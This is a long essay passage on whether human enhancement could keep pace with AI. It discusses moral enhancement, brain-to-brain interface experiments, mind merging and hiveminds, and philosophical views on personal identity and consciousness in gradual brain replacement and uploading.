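The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that raising intelligence alone could make the world more dangerous. They start from the fact that harming people is easier than helping them. A driver can kill several pedestrians in a moment but rarely gets the chance to save as many. Scientific progress increases the harm that a small group can do, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress and put its results within reach of more people.

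Enhancing intelligence could give more people the skill to make a weapon capable of destroying civilization. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million would use such a weapon and 10,000 people have the skill to make it. The expected number of people with both the skill and the will is 0.01. If enhancement raised the number with the skill to 10 million, the expected number with both would be 10.

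Persson and Savulescu add that human morality evolved in small groups. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they feel little more for a million victims than for one. Persson and Savulescu think better education might help but doubt it will be enough in time. They therefore want research into moral enhancement, which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, using drugs or genetic changes if necessary. They wrote mainly about weapons of mass destruction and climate change, but their description also fits a race to build AI well, since the developers are rewarded now for work that puts everyone else at risk later.

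The philosopher John Harris objects that people who could not choose to do wrong would lose a freedom worth having, and that doing good depends largely on reasoning well about what is good. Persson and Savulescu reply that a morally enhanced person would be no less free than someone who is already too decent to commit murder. Their reply is convincing for a person who chose the treatment, but less so for one who did not, such as Watson Cole in Naam's trilogy, whose captors forced him to feel their suffering. Yet a voluntary programme would mostly attract people who already care about others, and the one person in a million who most needs the treatment would stay away.

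It is also unclear which treatment would make people more moral. The hormone oxytocin once seemed promising because it appeared to make people more trusting. But experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues suggested that it made them favour their own group, one of the tendencies Persson and Savulescu want to correct. The people who designed and approved a moral enhancement would also have the same moral flaws as everyone else.

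Shulman mentions that a brain interface might let the leaders of the United States and China verify that they were telling each other the truth about a treaty on advanced AI. This wouldn't require anyone to become a better person. No such device exists, but it would work on people already in office, who will make these decisions long before any selected child reaches adulthood.

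## Linking brains to one another

People might try to keep pace with AI by linking their brains to each other instead of to a machine. The monks and protesters in Naam's novels do this with little effort. In real experiments on people, a sender has typically sent one yes or no at a time.

### Rats and monkeys

Much of the animal work comes from Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University. *When “I” becomes “We”* (Trimper, Wolpe and Rommelfanger, 2014) describes an experiment from 2013 in which rats learned that a light showed which of two levers would bring a reward. The researchers put recording electrodes into the motor cortex of some rats, called encoders, and stimulating electrodes into the same area of others, called decoders. While an encoder responded to the light, a computer converted its brain activity into pulses and delivered them to a decoder that had no light to guide it.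 Decoders did significantly better with the pulses than without them, when they did no better than chance. Encoders got an extra reward whenever their decoder was right, which gave them feedback on the link. The researchers also linked a rat in North Carolina to one in Brazil over the internet.

A choice between two levers conveys at most one bit. A decoder could also succeed by learning which pattern of pulses went with which lever, without sharing any of the encoder's experience.

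Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015), in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, went on to link the brains of four rats. They recorded from neurons in the rats' brains and stimulated the area that handles touch. One of the rats' tasks was to forecast the weather from a local airport's data. The rats did not know that they were forecasting anything or working together.

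In the same year Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, combined the brain activity of two or three monkeys to move a virtual arm. In one version two monkeys contributed equally to every movement. In another, one monkey controlled the horizontal position and its partner the vertical. Three monkeys could move the arm in three dimensions, with each monkey controlling two. After long training the monkeys coordinated better, and their brain activity became more correlated. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* attributes part of the improvement to noise cancelling out when the computer added the monkeys' signals. The computer combined these signals but sent nothing back through the monkeys' electrodes.

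### A yes or a no between people

Researchers who link human brains avoid surgery for ethical and safety reasons. They usually read the sender's brain with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up faint electrical activity through the scalp. They send signals to the receiver's brain with magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head.

*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first direct link between two human brains. The sender could see a computer game about defending a city from rockets but had no controls. The receiver, about a mile away, had a touchpad but couldn't see the game. When the sender intended to fire the cannon, a pulse to the receiver's motor cortex made the receiver's hand move. *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (Stocco, Prat and colleagues, 2015) adapts the guessing game. One person chose questions on a screen,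 the other answered through brain signals, and the asker received the answers through stimulation of the visual cortex.

In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) linked three people at a time. In each trial a block fell towards a gap at the bottom of a screen, as in Tetris, and the group had to decide whether to turn it upside down. The receiver made the decision but couldn't see the gap, while the two senders could. Each sender answered by attending to one of two lights, which flashed 17 times a second for yes and 15 for no, and the EEG showed which rhythm was stronger. The receiver then got one magnetic pulse for each sender, strong enough to make them see a flash of light if the answer was yes and too weak to do so if it was no. The receiver chose using the same kind of flashing lights, and the senders then saw the result and could send a correction.

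Five groups did 16 trials each and got 81.25 percent right on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The link clearly worked, but it carried very little information. The EEG detected which light a sender was attending to, not the thought that the block needed turning. The receiver saw either a flash or nothing, and already knew what each meant.

It was also slow. The software took 10 seconds to determine the senders' answers, and safety rules required eight seconds between the two pulses. Two bits in 18 seconds is about a tenth of a bit per second, less than a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's figure for ordinary speech.

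In 10 of the 16 trials, the software falsified one sender's advice. Receivers gradually learned to follow the other sender. Jiang and colleagues measured how much each sender's choices revealed about the receiver's, on a scale where perfect communication would be 1 bit per decision. The reliable sender scored 0.336 and the unreliable one 0.051. The small number of trials could bias these figures by about 0.045 bits, which is nearly the unreliable sender's whole score. The groups also did worse than their reliable senders on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

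Later experiments have linked different species and different parts of the nervous system. In *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg's Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface* (2019), a person steered a rat, but the rat couldn't answer. *A Brain to Spine Interface for Transferring Artificial Sensory Information* (2020) describes sending what one rat felt with its whiskers to another rat's spinal cord. A 2021 experiment, *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface*, passed speech sounds to a person through a guinea pig. Nam, Traylor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field in *Direct Communication Between Brains* and noted that even the more complex applications, such as answering questions, sent only binary information. BrainNet remains a standard example. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) cites it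 as a technology that could change warfare, but says it connected up to five people when it connected three.

### What it would take to join two minds

None of these experiments tried to turn two minds into one. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe how that might happen. They start from the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of a human brain. They suggest that joining two people's minds would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions.

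The corpus callosum has about 200,000 times as many fibres as a Neuralink implant has electrodes (1,024). This rough comparison overstates the gap because one electrode can pick up several neurons. But the fibres also deliver signals to particular cells in the other hemisphere, while Neuralink's users have so far only sent signals out.

Sotala and Valpola thought the remaining problem was "merely one of scaling up". Their example of existing technology was a 2006 implant with 96 electrodes. Between then and Neuralink's first operation in 2024, the number of electrodes per implant doubled about every five years. At that rate, it would take about 50 more years to reach a million and about 90 to reach 200 million.

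They expect a direct link with enough connections to have the opposite effect of cutting a brain in two. Each area of the cortex can interpret its input in several ways, and signals from other areas influence which interpretation it adopts, so the whole cortex tends to settle on the same object or event. Two linked brains would influence each other in the same way until they shared one focus of attention. Information that either person could consciously recall would become available to both.

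Merging two people directly would be a bad trade for anyone hoping to keep pace with AI, because the pair would know more between them but have one train of thought instead of two.

Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to connect people through exocortices. Each person would first integrate with their own artificial extension, which might take months or years because the brain and device would have to learn to interpret each other's signals. The extensions could then keep several trains of thought from interfering with one another while storing what they learned in a shared memory. A standard interface might eventually let strangers connect immediately, much as a common language lets them talk. They could exchange tastes, images, whole episodes and abstract ideas.

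An economist who merged with a physicist might notice that a problem in economics has the same structure as one in physics, a connection that only someone with deep knowledge of both would see. Without merging, the two could explain their fields to each other, but however fast they could communicate, they would first have to suspect that it was worth the trouble. If the economist could recall the physicist's knowledge like any other memory, the connection might simply occur to them.

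The proposal assumes that the cortex uses much the same method for every kind of information. Some evidence supports this. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the brain area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. People can also learn to see, to some extent, through a grid of electrodes on the tongue. But signals from an eye follow the regularities of a world the brain already has to deal with. Another person's thoughts about trade policy may be much harder to learn, because they have no such fixed relation to anything the receiving brain can check. Sotala and Valpola admit they skip over many details of how to build any of this.

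### One mind or two

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. If its fibres join the brain's two halves into one mind, cutting them should produce two minds.

Zohny and Savulescu's *When Two Become One* describes a typical experiment with these split-brain patients. A researcher flashes a word in the left half of the patient's view, which only the right half of the brain receives. The left half of the brain controls speech, so the patient reports seeing nothing. But the left hand, which the right half controls, picks out the object the word names. Asked why, the patient may make up a reason. In one famous case, researchers asked each half of a boy's brain what he wanted to be. The left half chose draftsman and the right half chose racing driver.

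Sotala and Valpola conclude that such patients have two conscious minds. This reading best supports the possibility of mind merging, because if cutting the fibres divides a mind, adding fibres between two people might unite their minds.

On a second reading, the patient still has one mind, but some of its parts have stopped sharing information. Outside the laboratory, these patients mostly act like one person. The two halves of the brain share a body, see the same room, and remain connected through deeper parts of the brain. If this reading is right, the corpus callosum carries information within a mind but doesn't create its unity, and a similar connection between two people might let them share information while leaving them two separate individuals.

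Zohny and Savulescu raise a third possibility, that each half of a healthy brain is conscious but only one half's experience gets reported. A merged couple could then talk as one person while a second consciousness went unreported, and nobody could discover it by asking them.

The number of fibres can't be all that matters. Some people are born without a corpus callosum and have relatively few problems, apparently because their brains learn to use other routes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to link brains with fewer than 200 million connections, though these people had their whole childhood to adapt.

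Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins joined at the head, come closer to what a brain-to-brain link might do. A bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and point to where someone has touched the other's body. Krista reacts when Tatiana eats a food that Krista dislikes. Each can move some of the other's limbs. They also say they talk to each other silently, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this.

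Some philosophers think that the twins share experiences, so that a single taste belongs to both girls. Others could reply that the bridge gives each brain its own copy of the signal, so each girl has her own, similar taste. No experiment can settle this directly, because the girls would give the same reports either way.

Either way, sharing sensations since before birth has not made the twins one thinker. They disagree about food, and they would have to be two people to hold a silent conversation.

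### How merged is merged

Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, distinguish two kinds of unity that tend to be confused in these cases. A group has rational unity if its members share beliefs, goals and plans closely enough to act as one agent. It has phenomenological unity if they share experiences. A well-run company has some rational unity but no phenomenological unity. The Hogan twins may have a good deal of phenomenological unity, but each still has her own likes and dislikes. A group mind in the full sense would need a high degree of both kinds.

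Zohny and Savulescu offer a longer list of eight factors. They imagine a "singular duo" at the far end of the scale, a couple who have become one psychology in two bodies. The table applies their factors to such a couple and to the people in BrainNet.

| Factor | BrainNet | Singular duo |
|---|---|---|
| Shared thoughts and memories | One yes or no at a time | All of them |
| Shared experience | None | Apparently a single experience |
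| Information rate | About 0.1 bits per second | Perhaps like that between brain halves |
| Duration and stability | One session | Long and stable |
| Each person's control over what they share | Almost complete | Little or none |
| Dependence on each other | Only to play the game | Needed for ordinary thinking |
| Sense of being one mind | None, though they knew they were a team | Strong |
| Speed of the merger | No merger took place | Sudden or gradual |

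Speed matters mainly for whether the original people survive, which is a separate question. Control is the most troubling factor because a deeper merger may require people to have less of it, as Zohny and Savulescu suggest. In the economist's case, the physicist can't decide beforehand what knowledge to hold back, because all of it has to be available before anyone knows which parts are relevant.

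One partner might also dominate the other or lock them out of the merged mind. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a woman, Sarah, whose partner can stimulate her brain through electrodes on her head. Whenever she starts to doubt the relationship, he uses them to strengthen her attachment, and she mistakes the feeling for her own. They say the technology could make such abuse easier to prove than ordinary coercive control, if the law required manufacturers to show users exactly how someone was using the link. This would help Sarah, who can take off the electrodes and read the record, but it would be less useful to someone whose judgement of the record also depended on the link.

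### Who is responsible for what linked people do

In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) ask who is to blame when linked people do something wrong. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, two people act together only if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and both know all this. The three monkeys who moved the virtual arm met none of these conditions because they didn't know the others existed. Lyreskog and colleagues still think the monkeys solved the task as a collective, so they want a theory that doesn't require shared intentions.

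The monkey example is less decisive than they suggest. Thousands of drivers can cause a traffic jam without acting as a group, and the monkeys may have been three separate animals whose efforts a computer added up. People linked closely enough would be harder to describe this way, because perhaps nobody could tell whose idea a decision was.

Suppose two people merge their minds, commit a crime and then disconnect. They might be responsible as a pair or as individuals, or the guilty party might have been the merged mind, which no longer exists. Lyreskog and colleagues tentatively suggest treating irreversibly merged people as one individual. If the people can separate, each would be responsible for what they intended or could have foreseen.

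That rule works reasonably well for two people. In a large network, where software weighs contributions from thousands of brains, perhaps no member could foresee what the network would do, and the rule would excuse everybody. A company or an army might find this attractive, so the law would probably also have to hold whoever designed and ran the network responsible. Lyreskog and colleagues add that the software might do some of the thinking. A network in which the software did most of the thinking would be an AI system with human advisers.

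### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen defend the most extreme form of merger, in which people dissolve into a collective and keep no separate moral standing. They ask readers to imagine a version of the Borg, the hive of cyborgs from *Star Trek*, that invites people to join instead of forcing them. They argue only that accepting the invitation could be one good choice among others.

They first argue for an open mind. Most Europeans in the late 1700s accepted slavery and colonialism, so people today should be wary of assuming their own values, including individualism, are final. This is a reason to consider hiveminds, but it doesn't show why anyone should want one, since the same argument would apply to any unfamiliar way of life.

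They give four arguments for a hivemind. It would let lovers and friends know each other fully. It would solve problems better, because progress increasingly depends on large teams in which no one understands the whole. It would make people more impartial, since they could no longer favour themselves over other members. And it could give their lives meaning as part of something larger that might never die.

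The argument from impartiality is the weakest of these. A hivemind that looked after all its members would be looking after itself, and it could be as selfish towards outsiders as any person or nation. Lyreskog and colleagues also doubt that joining minds would lead to a more impartial morality. Danaher and Petersen recognize that the argument from intimacy has a similar difficulty, because intimacy requires another person. They reply that lovers try to overcome their separateness anyway, but wanting to be closer to someone is different from wanting them to stop being a separate person.

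Critics also object that individuality is hard to give up. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a person has to settle on one plan of action because they have one body to act with. Danaher and Petersen answer that technology could change this, as Korsgaard accepts. Another objection is that communist regimes also sacrificed individuals to the group, with terrible results. Danaher and Petersen reply that those regimes never aimed at a single mind and lacked the technology to create one. This is true, but a government could still use the ideal of unity to silence dissenters, and better technology would help it do so.

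Danaher and Petersen therefore insist on consent and recommend trying a moderate merger before an irreversible one. But a trial may change what the person wants. Zohny and Savulescu consider someone who leaves written instructions to be disconnected if the merger alters her core values. It does alter them, and she now wants to stay connected. Her earlier consent to being disconnected was meant to protect her, but it now conflicts with what she says.

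### Whether a network of people could match AI

Danaher and Petersen compare hiveminds with individuals, who are easy to outperform. But people already overcome their individual limits with language, writing and institutions, so brain links would have to work much better than those methods to help people keep pace with AI.

A network can do more at once. At 10 bits per second each, a million people could together make 10 million bits' worth of deliberate choices every second. But the formula for a linked human and machine applies here too. If one percent of a job has to go through a single mind in sequence, adding people can't make the whole job more than a hundred times faster.

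Members also have limited attention. Ten people form 45 pairs, but a thousand form 499,500, far more than anyone could follow, however fast the link. Software would have to choose what each member received, as it does for the crowd in *Apex*, and whoever programmed it would have the same power as in the novel. A shared memory would avoid some of this if knowledge could become available without first passing through anyone's attention. This kind of memory is the most valuable part of Sotala and Valpola's proposal, but it has the least evidence behind it.

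Trust is a more plausible benefit. In large groups, people are tempted to leave the work to others, and they duplicate tasks because they don't know what their colleagues are doing. Sotala and Valpola suggest that merging could align each member's wishes with the group's and prove that everyone is committed. But they point out that people would need considerable trust before they agreed to merge. Two people might believe they both want communism and discover only after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Someone who knows other people's secrets would betray those secrets by joining. An enemy could create a flawed mind to sabotage the group from within.

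A limited link between brains might provide the most useful part of this trust. The leaders in Shulman's example need to know whether the other side is telling the truth about an AI treaty, and they could learn that without sharing memories or personalities.

Closer links may also make a group less wise. When many people estimate something independently, their errors partly cancel, as the monkeys' noise did. If they influence each other, they start to make the same errors. For n people of equal ability whose errors have an average correlation of r, the group's average is as accurate as that of

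n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people.

If a hundred people's errors have a correlation of 0.05, their combined judgment is only about as good as that of 17 independent people. At a correlation of 0.25, that number falls to about four, even for a group of a million. Linked people needn't always conform, and BrainNet's receivers learned to ignore bad advice. But each receiver had only two senders and saw after every trial whether the answer had been right. A group judging whether a new AI system is safe may not find out that it was wrong until too late.

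Groups can get some of the benefits without brain links. Lyreskog and colleagues mention software, modelled on insect swarms and bird flocks, that pools many people's judgements in real time. In experiments, it has improved forecasts of sports results and the diagnosis of pneumonia. Because everyone uses an ordinary screen, such a group can also add a thousand members without anyone needing surgery.

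AI systems can use all these methods too, and more easily. Anyone who has a model and enough chips can run another copy that starts with everything the first one learned, whereas a human colleague takes about twenty years to raise and train. Copies can exchange text far faster than people can read it, and developers can train the next version on what thousands of copies have learned. Sotala and Valpola pointed out in 2012 that if one uploaded worker were a tenth of a percent better than the next best and willing to be copied, employers might fill a whole profession with copies of that worker. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which can be copied without first scanning a brain.

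Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so by the formula above, a thousand of them may be worth only a few independent judges. People who think differently could catch some of their mistakes, if they are good enough at the task to know when the AI is wrong. They would be more useful if they hadn't merged, since separate people are more likely to disagree. AI developers can also get some of this variety by combining different models, though models trained on much the same text may still make many of the same errors.

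## Whether the person survives the merger

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with machines to avoid being left behind might not survive the merger, even if the surgery goes perfectly. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design, where customers can buy a chip that makes them brilliant at arithmetic or one that gives them the calm of a Zen master. The shop may soon add a package called Merge, which would gradually enhance all of a customer's mental functions and move them to the cloud over five years. The result might be someone else, even though it would remember the customer's childhood and answer to their name.

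### Schneider's argument

An essential property is a feature that a thing can't lose without ceasing to exist. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, gives the example of a café's espresso machine, which is still the same machine after the barista turns it off, but not after it melts. Her argument applies this idea to people:

1. A person has essential properties, and ceases to exist on losing any of them.
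2. Radical enhancement may remove one.
3. Nobody knows which properties are essential, because philosophers have disagreed about it for centuries.
4. Someone who buys Merge therefore risks ending their own existence, in which case another being would enjoy the sharper mind.

The argument is hard to refute because its conclusion is only that Merge might kill a customer, not that it would or how likely that is. Even a customer who finds one theory of the self more convincing than its rivals faces some risk that a rival is true.

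The argument also concerns what is good for the customer. If the aim is only for human values to persist, a successor with the customer's values might achieve it even if the customer had died.

### Four views of what a person is

On the psychological view, people survive by keeping enough of their memories, beliefs and character. The simplest version requires a person to remember being their earlier self, and Thomas Reid found a problem with it in 1785. In his example, an officer remembers being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard. Later, as a general, he remembers being that officer but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. Later versions therefore require only psychological continuity, an unbroken chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits. The general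 is then the same person as the boy because the officer links them.

This view allows chips in principle, but it doesn't settle how much they may change a person. Schneider thinks erasing a whole childhood would clearly be too much. She is unsure about adding a memory chip for law school, adding a new sense such as echolocation, or removing every trace of a bad relationship. Becoming superintelligent would probably require many changes of this intermediate size.

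The brain view holds that a person is a particular brain and body. On this view, a chip that works alongside intact tissue is fairly safe, but replacing the tissue eventually leaves too little brain for the person to survive. Schneider called this "brain drain" in an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. Kurzweil objects that neurons replace all their molecules within about a month, so a person can't be a fixed collection of matter. He is right about that, but a defender of the brain view can say that a person is a living organ, which can renew its molecules without being able to turn into silicon.

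Kurzweil prefers patternism, and compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. For a patternist, the pattern that matters is the way a brain processes information, which a computer might reproduce. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind exists at a particular time and makes things happen. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Schneider has suggested fixing this by identifying the mind with a running program, but two computers can run the same program.

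A Nautilus excerpt from Schneider's book *Artificial You* explains why this matters, using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but although the android wakes up with his memories, Jake climbs out of the scanner as ill as before. Patternism implies that both of them are Jake, although they are in different places and will lead different lives. A patternist could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time, so that only the man in the scanner is Jake. But this addition also rules out surviving an upload, which would mean that Naam's Su-Yong Shu died with her brain.

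Patternism is a poor guide for anyone who wants to become more intelligent. It is clearest about exact copies, which add nothing to a person's abilities. But an enhancement changes the pattern, and patternists have not established how much change a person can survive.

The fourth view is that there is no lasting self, only a series of experiences that people mistake for one. David Hume and many Buddhist philosophers held versions of it. On this view, survival is not at stake, but a person might still enhance themselves so that happier or wiser minds exist in future. Someone who buys Merge to live longer, however, is trying to preserve a self that, on this view, does not exist. The philosopher Christian Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, adds that some Buddhist schools regard the mind itself as ungraspable, which leaves engineers no definite pattern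 to copy.

| View | Added chip | Gradual replacement | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Survives if memories and character last | Survives if each stage keeps enough of the last | Disputed, since two copies could both qualify |
| Brain view | Survives if the brain stays intact | Dies once too little brain is left | Does not survive as the copy |
| Patternism | Unclear, because the chip changes the pattern | Survives if the pattern continues | Survives, but as every copy at once |
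| No lasting self | Nobody to survive | Nobody to survive | Nobody to survive |

Some people would add a soul to this list. They would have to decide whether the soul would stay with an altered brain, and they could not find out from a scan.

Philosophers disagree too much about survival to offer much guidance to someone considering the merger. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 percent leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent towards a biological one. In the same survey, 38 percent thought a traveller would survive a machine that destroys them and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, while 31 percent thought the traveller would die.

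### Egan's jewel

*Learning to Be Me* (Egan, 1995) imagines a world in which nearly everyone has a small computer called the jewel in their skull from childhood. The jewel receives the same sensory signals as the brain, and a device called the teacher adjusts it whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's. Most people "switch" in their early thirties. Surgeons give the jewel control of the body, check for a week that it agrees with the brain, and then throw the brain away. Friends who have already switched can't settle whether a person survives the procedure.

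The narrator dreads the switch. His parents switched without telling him, and he lived with them for three years without noticing. His former wife, who was terrified beforehand, writes afterwards that she is exactly the person she has always been. But her jewel was trained for decades to imitate her, so the letter doesn't show that she survived.

Two months before his operation, the narrator decides to order some apples from an online catalogue, but his hand moves on to the pears. He panics while his body calmly carries on with the day. Eventually he realizes that he is the jewel. The teacher has broken, and he has never controlled the body. If the surgeons discover that his thoughts differ from the brain's, they will correct him, which he regards as murder. He plans to hide the difference, but when he wakes after the switch he sweats and trembles so much that he is sure he has given himself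 away. Yet nobody corrects him. He keeps control of the body, while the man whose brain he imitated spends a week trapped inside it and then dies. The narrator guesses that the hospital noticed, erased the records and got rid of the only witness.

*Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide* reports that Schneider used the story in a Financial Times article to ask where a person ends and an implanted AI begins. While the teacher worked, a patternist could say that the brain and the jewel were one person with a spare part. That becomes hard to believe once the teacher fails, because the two then want different things and only one of them can live. If they are two people at that point, they may have been two all along, since the failure only stopped the teacher's corrections.

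A jewel that takes over at thirty replaces the brain all at once rather than gradually, even though it spends years in the head, because it only monitors the brain, which performs every function until the switch. Merge would instead hand over a few functions at a time. The proposal on LessWrong to connect a brain to a network that predicts its activity falls between the two, because that network would also write signals back into the brain.

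### A hundred small steps

Chalmers imagines a man named Dave who has 1 percent of his brain replaced each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After one month he is surely still Dave. Each later step is just as small, so it is hard to see how any of them could end his life. If none does, Dave is still the same person after a hundred months, when his brain is entirely silicon.

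In 2008, Schneider used nearly the same steps to argue against patternism. The final product is made entirely of new material, like a duplicate that a machine builds on another planet, and she is certain that such a duplicate isn't the original person. So a replica must have taken the person's place at some point. But no particular percentage of new material could mark that point, so she concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

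Both arguments rely on the lack of a sharp boundary, which isn't enough to prove either conclusion. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing them all does. Similarly, Dave might pass through a stage when there is no definite answer to whether he has survived. Chalmers accepts that survival could come in degrees, but he asks why anyone should think Dave is slowly dying when everyone's brain replaces its matter over the years.

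Chalmers is less sure about copying. Suppose a scan leaves Dave unharmed and creates a digital version of him. The biological Dave would naturally keep his house, friends and name, because he is Dave and the digital version isn't. It then seems odd that the digital version would have been Dave if the scan had destroyed the original brain. One answer is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The digital version would then be Dave if the biological one were gone, but this makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else.

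The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that a person might survive gradual replacement but not copying. A car that gets new parts at each service is still the same car, but if the mechanics threw away every part at once and built the same model from new ones, the result would be a different car. Weber attributes this to the way a lasting object largely causes its own later states. It can take on new parts only if enough established parts keep working while the new ones are integrated.

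He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, where a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97 are established at any moment once the process is under way. At five per unit the number is 85, and at ten it is 70. If all 100 are replaced at once, none are established, and the old object has played no part in running the new one.

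Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that the speed of replacement can't matter. They start from replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days, and see no point at which going faster would begin to kill the person. On Weber's account, speed does matter, because faster replacement leaves new parts less time to become established. But nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would take to become part of a brain, or how many established parts are enough. Someone who thinks that a person must be made of living tissue will also reject the comparison with cars.

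Merge has a further problem because it ends with the customer's mind in the cloud. Cloud companies routinely copy running software from one machine to another and delete the original. If people can survive gradual replacement but not copying, a customer could survive five years of gradual replacement and then die the first time a data centre moved their mind to a new server.

### Losing 5 percent a year

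Dave's circuits preserve everything about his mind, but enhancement changes the mind itself. Suppose that each year replaces 5 percent of a person's traits, chosen at random from all the traits they have at the time. After n years, the share of the original traits that remains is

0.95ⁿ.

| Years | Original traits left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 60 | 5% |

Each year's person shares 95 percent of their traits with the person of the year before, so continuity is never broken. Yet less than half of the original traits remain after 14 years, and almost none remain after 60. Merge would cause the same loss in its five years as the slower change does in 14 if it replaced about 13 percent of the person's traits each year.

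Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of this debate, distinguished connectedness from continuity. Connectedness is the number of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory that lasts or an intention they carry out. Parfit counted it as strong if it included at least half the direct links that people normally have from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. By roughly Parfit's standard, the person in the example is no longer strongly connected to their original self by year 14, but is still fully continuous with that self. Replacing the same 51 percent of traits overnight would break the chain, although the same amount of the person would be left.

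Parfit also argued that what matters in survival is continuity and connectedness, not identity. He imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, and both patients waking up with the person's memories and character. The two patients can't both be the original person, because they are not each other, and neither has a better claim to be that person. So the original person no longer exists. But if only one half had survived, most people would say the person had lived through the operation. It would be strange if the survival of the second half made the outcome as bad as death.

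If Parfit is right, losing an essential property need not be as bad as suicide, but that doesn't make Merge safe. The customer should ask how much of what they care about would be left. A package that replaced most of their memories and commitments would be a serious loss even if philosophers agreed that they had survived. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity, so the customer should be more worried by the 49 percent figure than reassured by the unbroken chain.

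The percentages give every trait equal weight, but losing love for one's children would change a person more than losing a taste for coffee. An enhancement that altered 1 percent of someone's traits could do more damage than 14 years of ordinary change if those traits were among the most important.

Parfit's view is also harder to accept from Jake's position in the scanner, because he still has a tumour even though the android has nearly everything Parfit thinks matters. Chalmers adds that if a person survives in the relevant sense as both the original and the copy, it is unclear why only the original should keep the house.

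### Whether anyone is still conscious

Whether the person survives and whether the result is conscious are separate questions. Jake's android might be conscious and still not be Jake. An upload could also behave just like the customer but feel nothing, and then there would be little point in asking whether it was the same person.

Chalmers holds that a good enough silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour can't change, so she still says that a tomato looks bright red. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would end all her conscious experience, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, she would at some stage see a grey tomato while sincerely insisting that it was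 red. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone whose mind otherwise worked normally could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness would stay.

A critic can reply that the woman's words are no evidence, because the circuits would make her say them whatever she experienced. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage, for example, insist they can see. But their thinking is damaged too, while Chalmers's patient reasons as well as ever, so the comparison only partly answers him.

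Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how neurons can be either. But people know from their own experience that brains produce consciousness, and they have no such evidence about chips. Coseru suspects that the difference lies in metabolism, because living things rebuild themselves and have a stake in staying alive, and chips don't. He argues that people are processes rather than things, so engineers can't improve them by swapping out parts. That goes too far, since a cochlear implant doesn't rebuild itself either, and its users hear through it. His doubt is more serious for a system with no living parts left.

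Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only circuits that do exactly what the original neurons did, and those wouldn't help anyone keep pace with AI. Merge would have to install parts that work differently. These would change the woman's behaviour, which the argument assumes stays the same.

Turner and Schneider hope an experiment could settle whether chips can support consciousness. In Schneider's chip test, surgeons use a chip to replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness while the patient is awake. If the patient says that colours have gone dull or that part of their vision has disappeared, the chip has failed. One failure might only mean the chip was badly designed, but if every kind of chip failed, Schneider would take it as a sign that AI can't be conscious, according to The Philosophers' Magazine.

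The test is better for detecting a bad chip than for confirming that a chip works. If the chip duplicates the old tissue perfectly, the patient will report no change whether or not anything has been lost. Turner and Schneider recognize this problem for identity, saying that no behaviour could distinguish a person from a perfect duplicate, but it applies just as much to consciousness. A patient who lost their sight in an accident and regained it through a chip would be better evidence, though a critic could still say that the chip had restored only the ability to talk about seeing.

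If chips can't support consciousness, Schneider told Horgan, then consciousness may limit how far people can enhance themselves. They would have to keep enough living brain to go on having experiences, while AI systems could grow without any living brain, so people might not be able to keep up.

### How much change a person can survive

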